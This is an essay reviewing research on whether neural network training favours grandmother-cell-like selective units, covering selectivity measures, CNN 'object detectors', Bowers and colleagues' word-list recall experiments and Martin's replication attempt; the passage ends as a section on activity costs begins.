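# Do training pressures favour highly selective, grandmother-cell-like units in neural networks?

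## Highly selective units, how they are measured, and what would count as a pressure

An artificial neural network consists of successive layers of simple computing elements called units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, applies a fixed function to that sum and outputs one number, its activation. Training adjusts the weights step by step to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. Nobody specifies what the "hidden" units, those between input and output, should respond to. Yet researchers sometimes find a hidden unit that is active for a single word, letter or kind of object and nearly inactive for everything else they test.

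A grandmother cell is a hypothetical neuron that fires when a person perceives one particular thing, such as their grandmother, in whatever form it appears. The name comes from a humorous story that Jerry Lettvin told his students at MIT around 1969. In the story, a neurosurgeon finds several thousand "mother cells" in the brain of Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of Philip Roth's novel, removes them all, and moves on to study grandmother cells. Jerzy Konorski had seriously proposed much the same idea in 1967, calling the cells gnostic neurons. For decades, though, textbooks used the grandmother cell mainly as a straw man when discussing other theories.

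In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga, Itzhak Fried and colleagues reported recordings from single neurons in patients with epilepsy. Some cells responded to pictures of Jennifer Aniston but not to pictures of the other people shown, and another responded to both Halle Berry's face and her name. These recordings are weaker evidence for grandmother cells than the nickname "Jennifer Aniston neuron" suggests. The researchers could show only a limited number of pictures and record only a few neurons, so they could not rule out that the same cell would respond to someone else, or that many other cells responded to Aniston. They interpreted the result as evidence for sparse coding, in which few neurons respond to any one thing. Artificial networks avoid both limits because a researcher can record every unit's response to every item.

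The joke reflects a dispute about how a brain or a network stores what it knows. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues defined the two positions in 1986, and Martin (2021) still uses their definitions in *Selectivity in Neural Networks*. A localist code has one unit for each thing it represents. In a distributed code, each thing is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. Ten on-off units can hold ten items in a localist code but 1,024 different patterns in a distributed one. Distributed codes can also give similar things similar patterns, which helps a network pick up regularities. Hinton and colleagues trained a network to map the spellings of 20 words to their meanings and found that removing any one hidden unit disrupted several words, whereas a localist code would have lost only one.

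Since then, the usual view has been that networks trained in this way use distributed codes throughout. A unit that responds to only one thing may challenge that view less than it appears to. Martin points out that the 1986 definitions describe a whole layer, and that a distributed code can include a few highly selective units.

### Selectivity and population sparsity

Selectivity describes how many stimuli one unit responds to, whereas population sparsity describes how many units respond to one stimulus. Writers on this subject can easily confuse the two. A 2009 table by Peter Földiák, which Martin reproduces, illustrates the difference with ten invented stimuli and ten units, marking a 1 wherever a stimulus activates a unit.

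| Stimulus | u1 | u2 | u3 | u4 | u5 | u6 | u7 | u8 | u9 | u10 | Share of units active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | · | · | · | 1 | · | · | · | · | · | 0.2 |
| 2 | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | 1 | 1 | · | 0.2 |
| 3 | · | · | · | 1 | · | · | 1 | · | · | · | 0.2 |
| 4 | · | · | · | · | 1 | · | · | · | · | · | 0.1 |
| 5 | 1 | · | · | · | 1 | · | · | · | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 6 | · | · | 1 | · | · | · | · | · | 1 | · | 0.2 |
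| 7 | · | 1 | · | · | · | 1 | · | · | · | · | 0.2 |
| 8 | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | 1 | 1 | · | 0.2 |
| 9 | 1 | · | 1 | · | 1 | 1 | · | · | · | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | · | · | 1 | · | · | · | · | · | 1 | · | 0.2 |
| **Share of stimuli** | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | **0.24** |

Stimulus 4 activates only u5, the sparsest representation possible. But u5 also responds to stimuli 1, 5 and 9, so it is not a grandmother cell for stimulus 4. Unit u2 responds only to stimulus 7, which makes it maximally selective (a low figure in the bottom row means high selectivity). But stimulus 7 also activates u6, and the table doesn't show which of the two units the rest of the network relies on. Only stimulus 3 fits a localist account, with two units that respond to it alone.

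The right-hand column and the bottom row have the same average because both count the same 24 ones among 100 cells. Anything that makes a layer quieter on average therefore makes its units respond to fewer stimuli on average, but it doesn't determine how those responses are distributed among the units. A quiet layer could have a few dedicated units and many broad ones, or no dedicated units at all.

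When stimuli belong to classes, a unit can be highly selective for a class but not for individual items. For example, a unit that responds to all ten cat pictures in a collection and to none of the dogs has perfect selectivity for the class but poor selectivity for items. Most of the research on image networks concerns selectivity for classes, while much of the older theory concerns selectivity for items.

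### Why single units can matter at all

Suppose a layer passed on its weighted sums unchanged. The input x is multiplied by a weight matrix W, and the next layer multiplies the result by a second matrix V, giving VWx. If we replace W by RW and V by VR⁻¹, where R is any rotation, the output is VR⁻¹RWx, which is still VWx. The network computes the same function with the same loss, but every unit in the middle now responds to a different mixture of inputs. Whether such a layer contained a selective unit would therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

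Real networks put a nonlinear function between the two matrices and apply it to each unit separately. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. If two units have weighted sums of 1 and −1, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the sums are first rotated by 45 degrees, they become (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The next layer would receive something different, so the units can no longer be rotated freely. They can still be reordered, and each can be rescaled by a positive factor, but neither changes what a unit is selective for. Such a layer has a privileged basis, meaning that the axes of its single units are special compared with arbitrary directions.

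A privileged basis permits selective units but does not require them, so experiments are needed to show whether trained networks align with it. Christian Szegedy and colleagues claimed in 2013 that random combinations of units looked just as meaningful as individual units. Bolei Zhou and colleagues tested this in 2017, as Martin recounts, by rotating the learned representations of image networks and counting the units that matched a recognisable visual concept. Random rotation reduced the number of these units by 80 per cent, and larger rotations reduced it more than smaller ones. This is good evidence that the alignment exists, but it does not show why. Networks could become aligned because aligned solutions are better or because they are easier to find.

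### Four ways to score a unit

Counting selective units requires a number, and a good part of the disagreement in this field comes down to which number people chose.

The class selectivity index, which Ari Morcos and colleagues adopted from neuroscience in 2018, compares a unit's mean activation over its best class, m, with its mean activation over everything else, r. The index is (m − r) / (m + r). For a unit whose activation never falls below zero, it runs from 0, when the two means are equal, to 1, when the other classes produce no activation. A value of 0.5 means that m is three times r.

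B-sel, a worst-case measure from Jeffrey Bowers's group at Bristol, is the activation of the least active member of the category minus the activation of the most active non-member. A positive value means that some threshold separates every member from every non-member.

A unit with a mean activation of 0.8 for buses and 0.1 for everything else has a class selectivity index of 0.7 / 0.9, or 0.78, which suggests a bus detector. But if its lowest activation for a bus is 0.5 and one fire engine activates it at 0.9, the gap is 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4. Martin records every such overlap as a B-sel of 0, meaning no selectivity. (In the Bristol group's original papers, a negative B-sel instead marked a unit *less* active for one category than for all the others.)

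Precision considers only the images that activate a unit most strongly. Zhou and colleagues introduced this approach in 2015. They took the top 60 images for a unit, asked people what the images had in common, and called the unit an object detector if more than three quarters of them fitted the description. Maximum informedness comes from signal detection theory. For any threshold, recall is the share of the class above it and specificity is the share of everything else below it. Informedness is recall + specificity − 1, and the measure takes the highest value over all thresholds and classes. Guessing gives 0. Suppose the bus unit is tested on 100 images of buses and 900 other images, and the fire engine is the only non-bus that activates it above 0.5. Its precision is then at least 59/60 and its maximum informedness is 0.999, but the fire engine alone makes its B-sel 0.

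Martin applied all four measures to small networks trained on iris flower measurements, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The 78 networks that learned their task had 9,547 working units in total. Four of those units show how much a unit's scores can differ between measures. Precision here is calculated over as many images as the class contains, or over all the images that activate the unit if there are fewer.

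| Unit | Class selectivity index | Precision | Maximum informedness | B-sel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris network, wide gap between classes | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.93 |
| Digit network, classes only just separate | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | under 0.01 |
| Digit network, active for one image in total | 1.0 | 1.0 | under 0.01 | 0 |
| Clothing network | 0.71 (class 5) | 0.53 (class 8) | 0.74 (class 9) | 0 |

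The unit in the third row is troubling because it got a perfect index despite being active for only one picture out of thousands. This happened because every other class had a mean of exactly zero. Such cases are not rare, since a fifth of all the units were inactive for more than 90 per cent of the items. The index can also be too low. A unit that is highly active for everything, and slightly more so for one class, gets an index of about 0.06 even if every member of that class activates it more than every non-member.

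This matters in the search for pressures because many of the candidates also make units silent more often. Among Martin's networks with one hidden layer, those with sigmoid units, whose activation varies smoothly between 0 and 1, had a mean index of 0.64, while those with ReLU units, which are silent more often, had 0.91. On maximum informedness, the figures were 0.77 for sigmoid and 0.82 for ReLU. Judged by the index alone, the activation function has a large effect on selectivity, but most of that effect may reflect how often the units are silent.

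The other measures also have limits. B-sel was zero for 70 per cent of the units, so it cannot detect a shift from broad to moderately narrow tuning. Maximum informedness is 1 for every unit that separates its class, however small the gap. Averages of any measure can also mislead. Mean informedness in these networks fell from 0.90 with 20 hidden units to 0.72 with 400, but some of that fall must be due to the dataset rather than network size. Iris units were by far the most selective, and iris supplied nine of the 14 successful networks with 20 units but only nine of the 23 with 400. This happened because all nine iris networks of each size succeeded, while the small networks often failed on the harder tasks.

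A unit can also be selective for a class by switching off for it. The most selective unit in Martin's thesis, from a clothing network, was fully active for every item except those of one class, for which it was completely off. Most studies look only for units that switch on, so they would miss this one.

According to Martin, Bowers and his co-authors counted a unit as localist if its B-sel exceeded 0.5 in a 2014 paper, 0.1 in a 2016 paper and 0.3 in a 2017 paper, so those counts can't be compared directly. The choice of measure also affects the count. Of 3,529 units in the digit networks, 1,403 passed the precision cut-off of 0.75, six had a B-sel above zero, and none reached 0.5. Martin found no sign of a separate population of units above any of these cut-offs and treats selectivity as a matter of degree. That seems right, at least until someone finds a natural break.

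### The "object detectors" of image networks

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) showed how much the choice of measure can matter. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, they re-examined networks in which other groups had reported highly selective units. (A CNN is a convolutional network, the standard design for image recognition in the 2010s.) They mainly studied AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection. They ran the 721,536 photographs that AlexNet classifies correctly through the network and examined 5,210 units in its last three hidden layers.

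None of those units was localist. Of the 2,239 units examined in the final hidden layer, 1,487 had a class selectivity index above 0.9, while 14 had a precision above 0.9. The hidden unit with the highest index, 0.94, had a precision of 0.11. Another had an index of 0.81 for both maypoles and chainsaws, yet orangutans made up the largest share of its top images, at 14 per cent.

The most instructive case is a unit that responds to Monarch butterflies. Its precision over the top 60 images was 0.98 and its index was 0.92, so by the standard of 2015 it is a butterfly detector. But the collection held 1,241 Monarchs, and the 59 in the top 60 were only 5 per cent of them. The rest were spread over the entire range of activation, and 72 did not activate the unit at all. The unit therefore responds to something that is more common in pictures of Monarchs than in other pictures, rather than to the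 butterfly itself.

Gale and colleagues put more weight on two other figures, and both need some care. The first is that no unit ranked more than 8 per cent of its class above the first image from another class. Like B-sel, this measure depends on a single image from outside the class, and among some 720,000 such images, one mislabelled photograph would be enough to give a good unit a low score. The second figure concerns the unit with the highest maximum informedness, 0.91, also for Monarchs. They report that more than 99 per cent of the images above its best threshold showed something else. Their counts allow about 98 per cent at most, because an informedness of 0.91 limits false alarms to 9 per cent of the other images, or roughly 65,000, against 1,241 Monarchs.

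Either percentage looks damning largely because monarchs are rare in the dataset. They make up fewer than two photographs in a thousand, so a unit that responded to only 0.2 per cent of the other photographs would still respond to more of those than to monarchs. The figure does show that no single hidden unit could replace the classifier, but it is a poor measure of how narrowly a unit is tuned. The spread of the unit's activations across monarch photographs is better evidence.

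They found the same pattern in two later networks, GoogLeNet and VGG-16. There the label "detector" came from a method called Network Dissection, which compares the area of an image where a unit is active with the area that human annotators have marked as, say, a bus. It divides the overlap of the two areas by their combined extent and calls the unit a detector if the result is above 0.04. The highest-scoring bus unit in the GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet had no buses among the 100 images that activated it most, and no bus unit in any of the networks they tested had more than 58 bus images in its top 100. ImageNet gives each photograph one label, so a bus in the background of a street scene would count as an error. The true figures may therefore be somewhat higher, but they would have to be much higher to justify the word "detector".

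People looking at pictures did no better. Gale and colleagues generated images to activate each unit as strongly as possible and asked volunteers whether the images showed a common object. At least four in five volunteers said yes for 59 per cent of the units in AlexNet's output layer, where training assigns each unit a class. In the two hidden layers they tested, the figure was under 5 per cent.

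Bowers is a co-author, and the result agrees with his own theory, which predicts few highly selective units in a network that handles one image at a time. The criticism has nonetheless had some influence outside his group. Matthew Leavitt and Morcos cite an earlier version of it, and their experiments raise or lower selectivity during training by including the class selectivity index in the loss.

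Even if a unit scores well on every selectivity measure, the scores only describe what activates it. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and found one unit whose activation alone distinguished positive reviews from negative ones with 92.3 per cent accuracy, against 92.9 per cent for the full model. Jonathan Donnelly and Adam Roegiest found such a unit again in 2019, and switching it off had almost no effect on performance. A classifier fitted to 100 randomly chosen units from the same network did better than the sentiment unit on its own. Information about sentiment was also spread across the rest of the network, so the network could do without its highly selective unit.

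### What would count as a pressure

A pressure towards selective units is a property of the objective, the architecture, the data or the training procedure that makes more selective solutions better or easier to reach. Possible examples are a penalty on activity in the loss, a task that requires several items in memory at once, and noise during training, but whether any of these has that effect needs to be tested. The claim that "training favours selective units" can also mean more than one thing.

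A pressure towards selective units can mean that selective solutions have a lower loss than distributed ones. This is a claim about the best weights a network could have, and in a small enough case we can check it without training by writing down a solution of each kind and computing their losses. If the selective solution has the lower loss, any optimiser good enough to find the minimum will reach it.

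A pressure can also mean that training reaches selective solutions more easily than distributed ones that would do just as well. Comparing losses can't detect this, because the losses are equal. The evidence has to come from training many times with different starting weights and counting how often each kind of solution appears. This kind of pressure may vanish if the optimiser or initial weights change, whereas a difference in loss would remain.

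Selective units may also appear without either. Some units in a large layer will respond to very few stimuli by chance. If every unit in a table like Földiák's responded to each stimulus independently with probability 0.24, the average in his, about one unit in five would respond to exactly one stimulus (his table has three in ten). With 1,000 stimuli and the same level of activity, almost no units would do so. But if activity were so low that each unit responded to one stimulus in 1,000 on average, more than a third of the units would respond to exactly one. Real units do not respond independently to similar stimuli, so these numbers are only a rough baseline. Still, layers with very low activity can contain many one-item units even when nothing in training favoured a match between units and items, so a count of selective units alone is not evidence of a pressure.

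"Superposition" has two unrelated meanings in this literature, and the arguments based on them support opposite conclusions. The superposition catastrophe, which Frank Rosenblatt described in 1961 and Christoph von der Malsburg in 1986, occurs when several distributed patterns are active at once and blend. In Földiák's table, stimulus 1 activates u1 and u5, and stimulus 4 activates only u5. When both are presented together, the active units are u1 and u5, the same as for stimulus 1 alone, so the layer's activity no longer shows that stimulus 4 is present. Dedicated units avoid this problem, which is why Bowers and his co-authors expect to see them in networks that recall lists of words.

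In recent work on interpreting networks, the term "superposition", used alone, means that a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, in directions that overlap. A feature is any property of the input that the network represents, whether with one unit or with a direction across many. When features outnumber units, reserving a unit for one feature uses up a dimension that several could have shared, so units are expected to respond to several unrelated things.

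## The view that selective units stop items from interfering with one another

Bowers and his colleagues argue that networks learn selective units because these avoid the superposition catastrophe, in which distributed patterns blend when several are active at once. If so, selective units should appear in networks trained to hold several items at once but not in networks trained on one item at a time.

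Rosenblatt illustrated the problem with four units, in an example that Martin retells. One unit is active when a triangle is in view and another when a square is. A third is active when a shape is in the upper half of the visual field, and a fourth when a shape is in the lower half. This works well for one shape at a time, since a triangle at the top activates only the "triangle" and "upper" units. But a triangle above a square activates all four units, and so does a square above a triangle, so later parts of the network cannot distinguish the two scenes.

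One remedy is to have a unit for each combination of shape and place. A triangle above a square then activates "upper triangle" and "lower square", and a square above a triangle activates the other two units. Two shapes and two places require four units, the same number as with separate units for shapes and places, but ten shapes and ten places require 100 units instead of 20.

Rosenblatt's triangle unit was perfectly selective for triangles, but this did not prevent interference between items. Units that are selective for the parts of items do not stop the whole items from blending, which matters for the experiments with words.

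### Networks that recall lists of words

Bowers, Ivan Vankov and colleagues tested the idea in *Neural networks learn highly selective representations in order to overcome the superposition catastrophe* (2014). They adapted a model of human short-term memory from Botvinick and Plaut's *Short-term memory for serial order* (2006). The model is a recurrent network, so its hidden layer receives its own previous activations along with each new input. After the third word of a list, the hidden layer still carries traces of the first two. Botvinick and Plaut believed that their network recalled lists using overlapping distributed patterns. If they were right, the superposition catastrophe would be a much smaller problem than Bowers supposed.

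In the 2014 set-up, as Martin describes it, the words came from an invented language with 30 letters: ten consonants that could start a word, ten vowels or vowel pairs, and ten consonants that could end one. That allows 1,000 words, from which the researchers drew a vocabulary of either 30 or 300. Each network had 200 hidden units and trained on lists of a single length (1, 3, 5 or 7 words). It received the words of a list one at a time and then had to switch on the output units for all of them together, regardless of order.

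For the small vocabulary, the researchers also varied how much the inputs overlapped. In the easiest version, each word had its own input unit. In the hardest, each letter was a pattern over three input units, and different letters could share units, so "ban" and "bop" shared all three units for b and two of the units for n and p.

After training, the researchers presented single words and recorded the hidden units. They counted a unit as localist if its B-sel was above 0.5, or below −0.5 for a unit that switched off for its word. One unit had a B-sel of 0.9 for the word "gus".

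With 30 words, every network learned the task perfectly. The number of word units rose with list length and with the overlap between inputs. In the hardest condition, with lists of seven words and overlapping letters, an average of 21 of the 30 words had their own unit. Networks trained on single words typically had less than one localist unit each.

With 300 words, more than the number of hidden units, the networks developed no word units. Networks trained on lists developed units for single letters instead, but the other networks did not.

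| Words per list (vocabulary of 300) | Accuracy | Average number of letter units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 |
| 3 | 95% | 6 |
| 5 | 80% | 28 |
| 7 | 20% | 28 |

These results fit the theory well, because longer lists and more similar inputs both make blends harder to separate, and both increased the number of selective units. The networks trained on single words are the most important comparison, because they had the same vocabulary and number of units but never had to keep two words apart. In a 2014 press release, *Why do some neurons respond so selectively to words, objects and faces*, the University of Bristol explained the reasoning with characters from *Friends*. If RACHEL, MONICA and JOEY each have a unit, all three units can be active without ambiguity.

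The letter units are harder to explain this way, because they recreate Rosenblatt's problem. If a network held "ban" and "cop" only as two first letters, two vowels and two last letters, the same letters would also fit "bap" and "con", "bon" and "cap", or "bop" and "can". Five words with no repeated letters can be recombined in (5!)², or 14,400, ways. Only 300 of the 1,000 possible words were in the vocabulary, which rules out most of these lists. But if the vocabulary was a random sample, more than 50 of the wrong lists would still consist entirely of vocabulary words.

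Yet the network recalled lists of five with 80 per cent accuracy, so it must have stored which letters belonged together, either in its less selective units or in small differences between the activations of its letter units. The letter units may have reduced the ambiguity, but a more distributed code must have resolved what remained.

### Recalling words the network has never seen

Many researchers thought that networks needed distributed codes to generalise to new items, because these codes give similar items similar patterns. *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information in a selective manner* (Bowers, Vankov and colleagues, 2015; dated by Martin to 2016, when it appeared in print) challenged this view. The study used the same invented language and again 200 hidden units, but the network now had to reproduce each list in order, spelling out every word with three letter units. Training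 continued until the network could recall half of all lists of six familiar words, which is roughly what people can manage.

A network trained to recall lists drawn from 300 words recalled new words almost as well as familiar ones, whereas one trained on lists drawn from only 30 words failed almost completely on new words. The same kind of network produced 81 per cent of new words correctly after training on the same 30 words one at a time. The small number of words therefore cannot fully explain the failure, and the need to recall lists was at least partly responsible.

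They argue that a network with distributed codes can handle an ambiguous blend by guessing the familiar words most likely to have produced it, a bias Botvinick and Plaut had proposed for their own model. With only 30 words the guess is usually right, but it makes the network worse at recalling words it was not trained on. With 300 words, too many familiar lists fit each blend, so guessing fails and the network develops letter units. These units reduce the need to guess and, as a side effect, allow the network to recall new words.

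The hidden units fit this account, since only the network trained on lists from the large vocabulary had selective units. It had 33 letter units with a B-sel above 0.1 in either direction. Four of these switched off for their letter, and 14 of the 33 had a B-sel above 0.5. The researchers repeated all four training conditions five times, and selective units again appeared only with lists from the large vocabulary.

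The network had also trained for longer than the others, so the difficulty of the task might have produced its selective units. Bowers and colleagues tested this by training networks with 100, 50, 25 and 10 hidden units on single words from the large vocabulary. The smallest network needed ten million trials to learn the words, but none of the four had a unit with selectivity above 0.5.

They also used their theory to predict how selective the units would be in three published models, which they retrained. They expected no strongly selective units in a model that had failed to recall new letters, and many in two models that had succeeded with new syllables. The first model had no units with selectivity above 0.5, and the other two had 18 and 12. This is probably the best evidence in the paper, because the models differed in size and training, and other researchers had designed one of the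 successful ones.

These networks differed greatly in the selectivity of single units but only modestly in population sparsity. A typical word activated 20 per cent of the hidden units above 0.5 in the network without letter units and 14 per cent in the network with them.

### What happens when the letter units are removed

Bowers and colleagues removed the letter units one at a time and tested the network on all 1,000 words. Removing a single unit out of 200 had a large and specific effect. The network failed on an average of 25 per cent of the words containing the letter that the unit switched on for, but on 1 per cent or less of the other words.

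The results for individual units are less favourable to the theory, because more selective units were not more important to this network. Removing the most selective unit, which had a B-sel of 0.99 for the letter i, made no difference. Removing another unit for i, with a B-sel of only 0.42, made the network fail on every word containing the letter. In an average of the published results for the 29 units that switched on for a letter, removing one of the 14 units with a B-sel of 0.5 or more caused failures on about 16 per cent of the relevant words. Removing one of the 15 less selective units caused failures on about 33 per cent.

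Some letters had two units, so one could have compensated for the loss of the other. But n, x and z each had only one, and the network still recalled every word containing those letters after that unit was removed. Bowers and colleagues acknowledge this for x and conclude that the network probably also had a distributed code for it. Martin goes further and interprets the partial losses as a sign that even the selective units belonged to distributed codes. In a purely localist code, removing a letter's only unit should remove the letter altogether.

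The removal test is also a limited test of the theory because it presented words one at a time, so the network never had to keep two words apart. Other networks kept words apart without selective units. Removing units while the network recalled lists would show whether the letter units prevent items from blending.

### Keeping new learning from erasing old

A related argument concerns interference between items learned at different times. David Marr proposed in 1971 that the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, uses very sparse codes so that it can store a new event without damaging older memories. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen found that an artificial network with distributed codes can lose what it has learned when it rapidly learns something new, which they called catastrophic interference. As Bowers and colleagues recount, James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and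 Randall O'Reilly built on this contrast in a 1995 theory in which the hippocampus learns quickly with sparse, selective codes and the cortex learns slowly with distributed codes that generalise.

The reason for the interference is easy to see in a single output unit that takes a weighted sum of hidden activations. Suppose the network learns a new item whose hidden pattern is x. The usual learning rule changes the weights by

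Δw = ηex,

where e is the error at the output and η sets the size of the step. For an old item with hidden pattern y, the output then changes by

ηe(x · y),

where x · y is found by multiplying the two patterns unit by unit and adding the results. If no unit is active for both items, this is zero and the old item is safe. Sigmoid and ReLU units never have negative activations, so with these units the overlap can be zero only if the two items use completely separate sets of units. If that were true of every pair of items, no unit would respond to more than one item.

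But a network can keep interference low without giving each item its own unit. If each item activates a random 1 per cent of the units, learning one item changes the output for another by about a hundredth as much as it changes the output for the first. With 1,000 items, each unit would still respond to about ten of them. The argument therefore supports sparse codes with little overlap, and it supports grandmother-cell-like units only if the network can tolerate almost no interference.

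Training also doesn't necessarily favour the codes that would help a network. Standard training mixes old and new examples, so the network keeps training on the old ones and protecting them from interference would bring little benefit. When training presents tasks one after another, selective codes would help, but each step reduces the loss on the current example, and that loss doesn't measure the damage to earlier ones. Training would need an addition, such as a penalty for forgetting, to favour selective codes.

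Later work has also softened the strict division between fast learning and generalisation. According to Bowers and colleagues, Dharshan Kumaran and McClelland argued in 2012 that a network with sparse codes can also generalise by using recurrent connections. In 2013 McClelland argued that distributed codes can allow fast learning when new facts fit what the network already knows. Interference therefore depends on how well new material fits existing knowledge, as well as on the code.

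### Plaut and McClelland's objections

Plaut and McClelland (2010) argued against dedicated units in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, a reply to a 2009 article in which Bowers defended grandmother cells in the brain. The paper predates the experiments with word lists, but much of its argument applies to them.

They argue that a network's codes depend on its task. When similar inputs need similar outputs, a dense code helps the network generalise. When similar inputs need unrelated outputs, as in recognising words or faces, a sparser code reduces interference. They regard all of these as distributed codes, which can vary continuously in how many units are active and in how similar each unit's preferred inputs are to one another. On this view, a harder memory task would be expected to produce more selective units. The disagreement is about whether those units are dedicated to single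 items or are just the most selective units in a distributed code.

Plaut and McClelland also point out that a unit's activity alone may not show whether it is localist. Their example is a well-known model of reading that has a unit for every word and, below those, a unit for every letter in each position. The letter units are localist for letters but distributed for words, because each word activates several of them and each of them is active for many words. The model stores its knowledge of the word "time" in the connections of a single word unit, so removing that unit removes the word. By this standard, the partial losses in the 2015 network suggest distributed knowledge more than localist knowledge.

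Bowers (2017), in *Using single unit recordings in PDP and localist models*, describes a model of reading with a dedicated unit for each of about 30,000 words. Each unit responded to about 50 words on average, so the unit for DOG was also partly active for LOG and FOG. A neuron that responds to dozens of things could therefore still be dedicated to one of them. This is a fair defence of grandmother cells in the brain, but it also makes the need for dedicated units less of a reason to expect units that respond to only one thing.

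Plaut and McClelland's most basic objection is that it is often unclear what "one thing" is. They imagine a piece of toast that Bowers ate one morning in 2009. He saw it only once, so he must have recognised it through his experience of other toast. A single unit for all toast would ignore differences that sometimes matter, such as the kind of bread or what is on it. A separate unit for every piece would help him recognise the next piece only if many of these units contributed, and the knowledge would then be distributed across them.

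The word lists avoid this difficulty because every b is identical to every other b. Martin suggests that selective units may therefore have unusually few drawbacks here, since the network has no differences between examples of a letter to lose, and every word is equally likely to appear anywhere in a list. He also considers the opposite possibility, that real language would increase the need for selective units because a network would have much more to keep track of and a greater risk of confusing items.

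### Networks that recall lists without strongly selective units

Martin tried to reproduce the 2014 findings in newer software, using the version of the task with overlapping letters. He ran three experiments with 40 networks each, five for every combination of vocabulary and list length. Two of the experiments used simple recurrent units, as the 2014 study did, and the other used long short-term memory units (LSTMs), whose learned gates control what each unit stores, passes on and forgets. He also recorded every unit at every position in a list, whereas the 2014 study tested only single words.

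None of the 120 networks had a unit with a B-sel above 0.5. Martin therefore also counted word units using a cut-off of 0.1.

| Martin's networks | Word units, lists of 1 (30 words) | Word units, lists of 7 (30 words) | Highest B-sel for a word | Lists of 7 correct (300 words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent, smaller starting weights | 14.4 | 17.6 | 0.26 | 29% |
| Simple recurrent, larger starting weights | 39.0 | 39.4 | 0.47 | 36% |
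| LSTM | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 98% |

The table gives the average number of word units per network at the first position in the list. Networks that had to remember seven words had about as many word units as those that saw only one, even though a network that sees one word has nothing to keep apart. Letter units did not predominate in the larger vocabulary either. At the loosest cut-off, where any gap at all counts, Martin found averages of 22 to 31 letter units with 30 words and almost none with 300, the reverse of the 2014 pattern.

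The LSTM results are the strongest evidence against the theory. The LSTMs recalled 98 per cent of seven-word lists from the large vocabulary, compared with about 20 per cent for the 2014 networks, yet they had no word or letter units, even by Martin's loose standards. He measured only the units' outputs, not their gates, so he could have missed selective activity inside a unit. But the output layer received only these unselective outputs.

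Many of the selective units he did find had preferences that changed with position in the list. In the experiment with smaller starting weights, only about a third kept the same preference at every position. Some of the letter "detectors" in the 2014 study might also work only at the start of a list, but the study did not test them in this way.

Martin's finding that list length had no effect is less secure than the LSTM result. His statistical tests appear to combine the two vocabularies, and the large difference between them could hide a smaller effect of length. In the simple recurrent networks with larger starting weights and 300 words, the average number of word units across list positions rose from 1.4 for single words to 8.0 for lists of seven. This rise could be a weak form of the effect Bowers predicted, or it could come from the analysis, since Martin left out items that the network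 got wrong. Longer lists produce more errors, and with fewer words left to compare, one word is more likely to be clearly separated from the rest.

### How overlapping patterns can stay separate

A small example shows why a network may not need dedicated units. Suppose three items have the patterns (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1), so that every unit responds to two of the three. If the activations add together, the three possible pairs produce (1, 2, 1), (2, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2). These sums are all different, so the network can tell which two items are present. If the units can only be on or off, every pair produces (1, 1, 1), and the network can't tell the pairs apart.

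The sum of several patterns determines which patterns were added whenever the patterns are linearly independent, meaning that no pattern is a weighted sum of the others. Rosenblatt's patterns are not independent, because the patterns for an upper triangle and a lower square have the same sum as those for an upper square and a lower triangle. Thirty words can easily have independent patterns over 200 units. The patterns for 300 words cannot all be independent over 200 units, but two lists of seven contain at most 14 different words, so their sums will still differ unless the patterns are related in some special way.

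The arithmetic does not guarantee that training will produce such a code, because recurrent networks do not simply add patterns and the output layer must be able to detect differences that may be small. But it does mean that the superposition catastrophe is a problem only for particular distributed codes, especially those whose units saturate.

A network can also avoid interference by not keeping several items active over the same units at once. Bowers and colleagues describe models that store a list in their connection weights and recall one item at a time. They also mention a proposal that patterns could be active one after another, each for a brief moment. Transformers, the design behind most current language models, keep a separate set of activations for each position in the text, so they have less need to fit a whole list into one layer. An argument based on small recurrent networks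 may therefore apply only weakly to transformers.

### How far the failed replication goes

Martin could not reproduce the original experiment exactly. The 2014 networks used an unusual version of gradient descent called "Doug's momentum", which was specific to their software. They also began each list with hidden activations of 0.5, whereas Martin's began at zero. When he combined these settings with the original range of starting weights, his networks did not learn the task at all, even after he tried several learning rates and consulted Vankov, who had run the original simulations. He concludes that the two set-ups differ in some other way that he has not identified. Only a rerun in the original software could show whether the 2014 result is reliable.

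The original result therefore still needs an explanation. Selective units were common in networks trained on lists and rare in those trained on single words, so list training had some effect under those conditions. That effect may have depended on the optimiser and the starting weights, particularly as Martin found that his simple recurrent networks were about as selective before training as after it. He also did not repeat the 2015 experiment on ordered recall, so he did not test the link that Bowers and colleagues reported between letter units and new words.

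Superposition cannot be the only cause of selective units. Bowers reports that he and Vankov found 16 units, out of 500 hidden units, that each responded to one person's face in a network that was given one photograph at a time. Recalling several items also does not require selective units, since the LSTMs did it without them. At most, the list experiments support the claim that, for some simple recurrent networks, selective solutions are easier to reach than distributed ones when the items would otherwise blend. They do not establish that the selective solutions have a lower loss.

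## The view that activity costs favour one factor per unit

Neuroscientists have long suspected that pressure to be efficient shapes what single neurons respond to. In 1961 Horace Barlow proposed that sensory neurons reduce redundancy, so that each one carries information that the others do not. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field built a model on a related principle. It reconstructed patches of natural photographs by adding together learned patterns, with a penalty for using many at once. The learned patterns resembled the edges and bars to which neurons in the visual cortex respond. An edge detector is far from a grandmother cell, but the model suggested that a penalty on activity could give single units a recognisable meaning.

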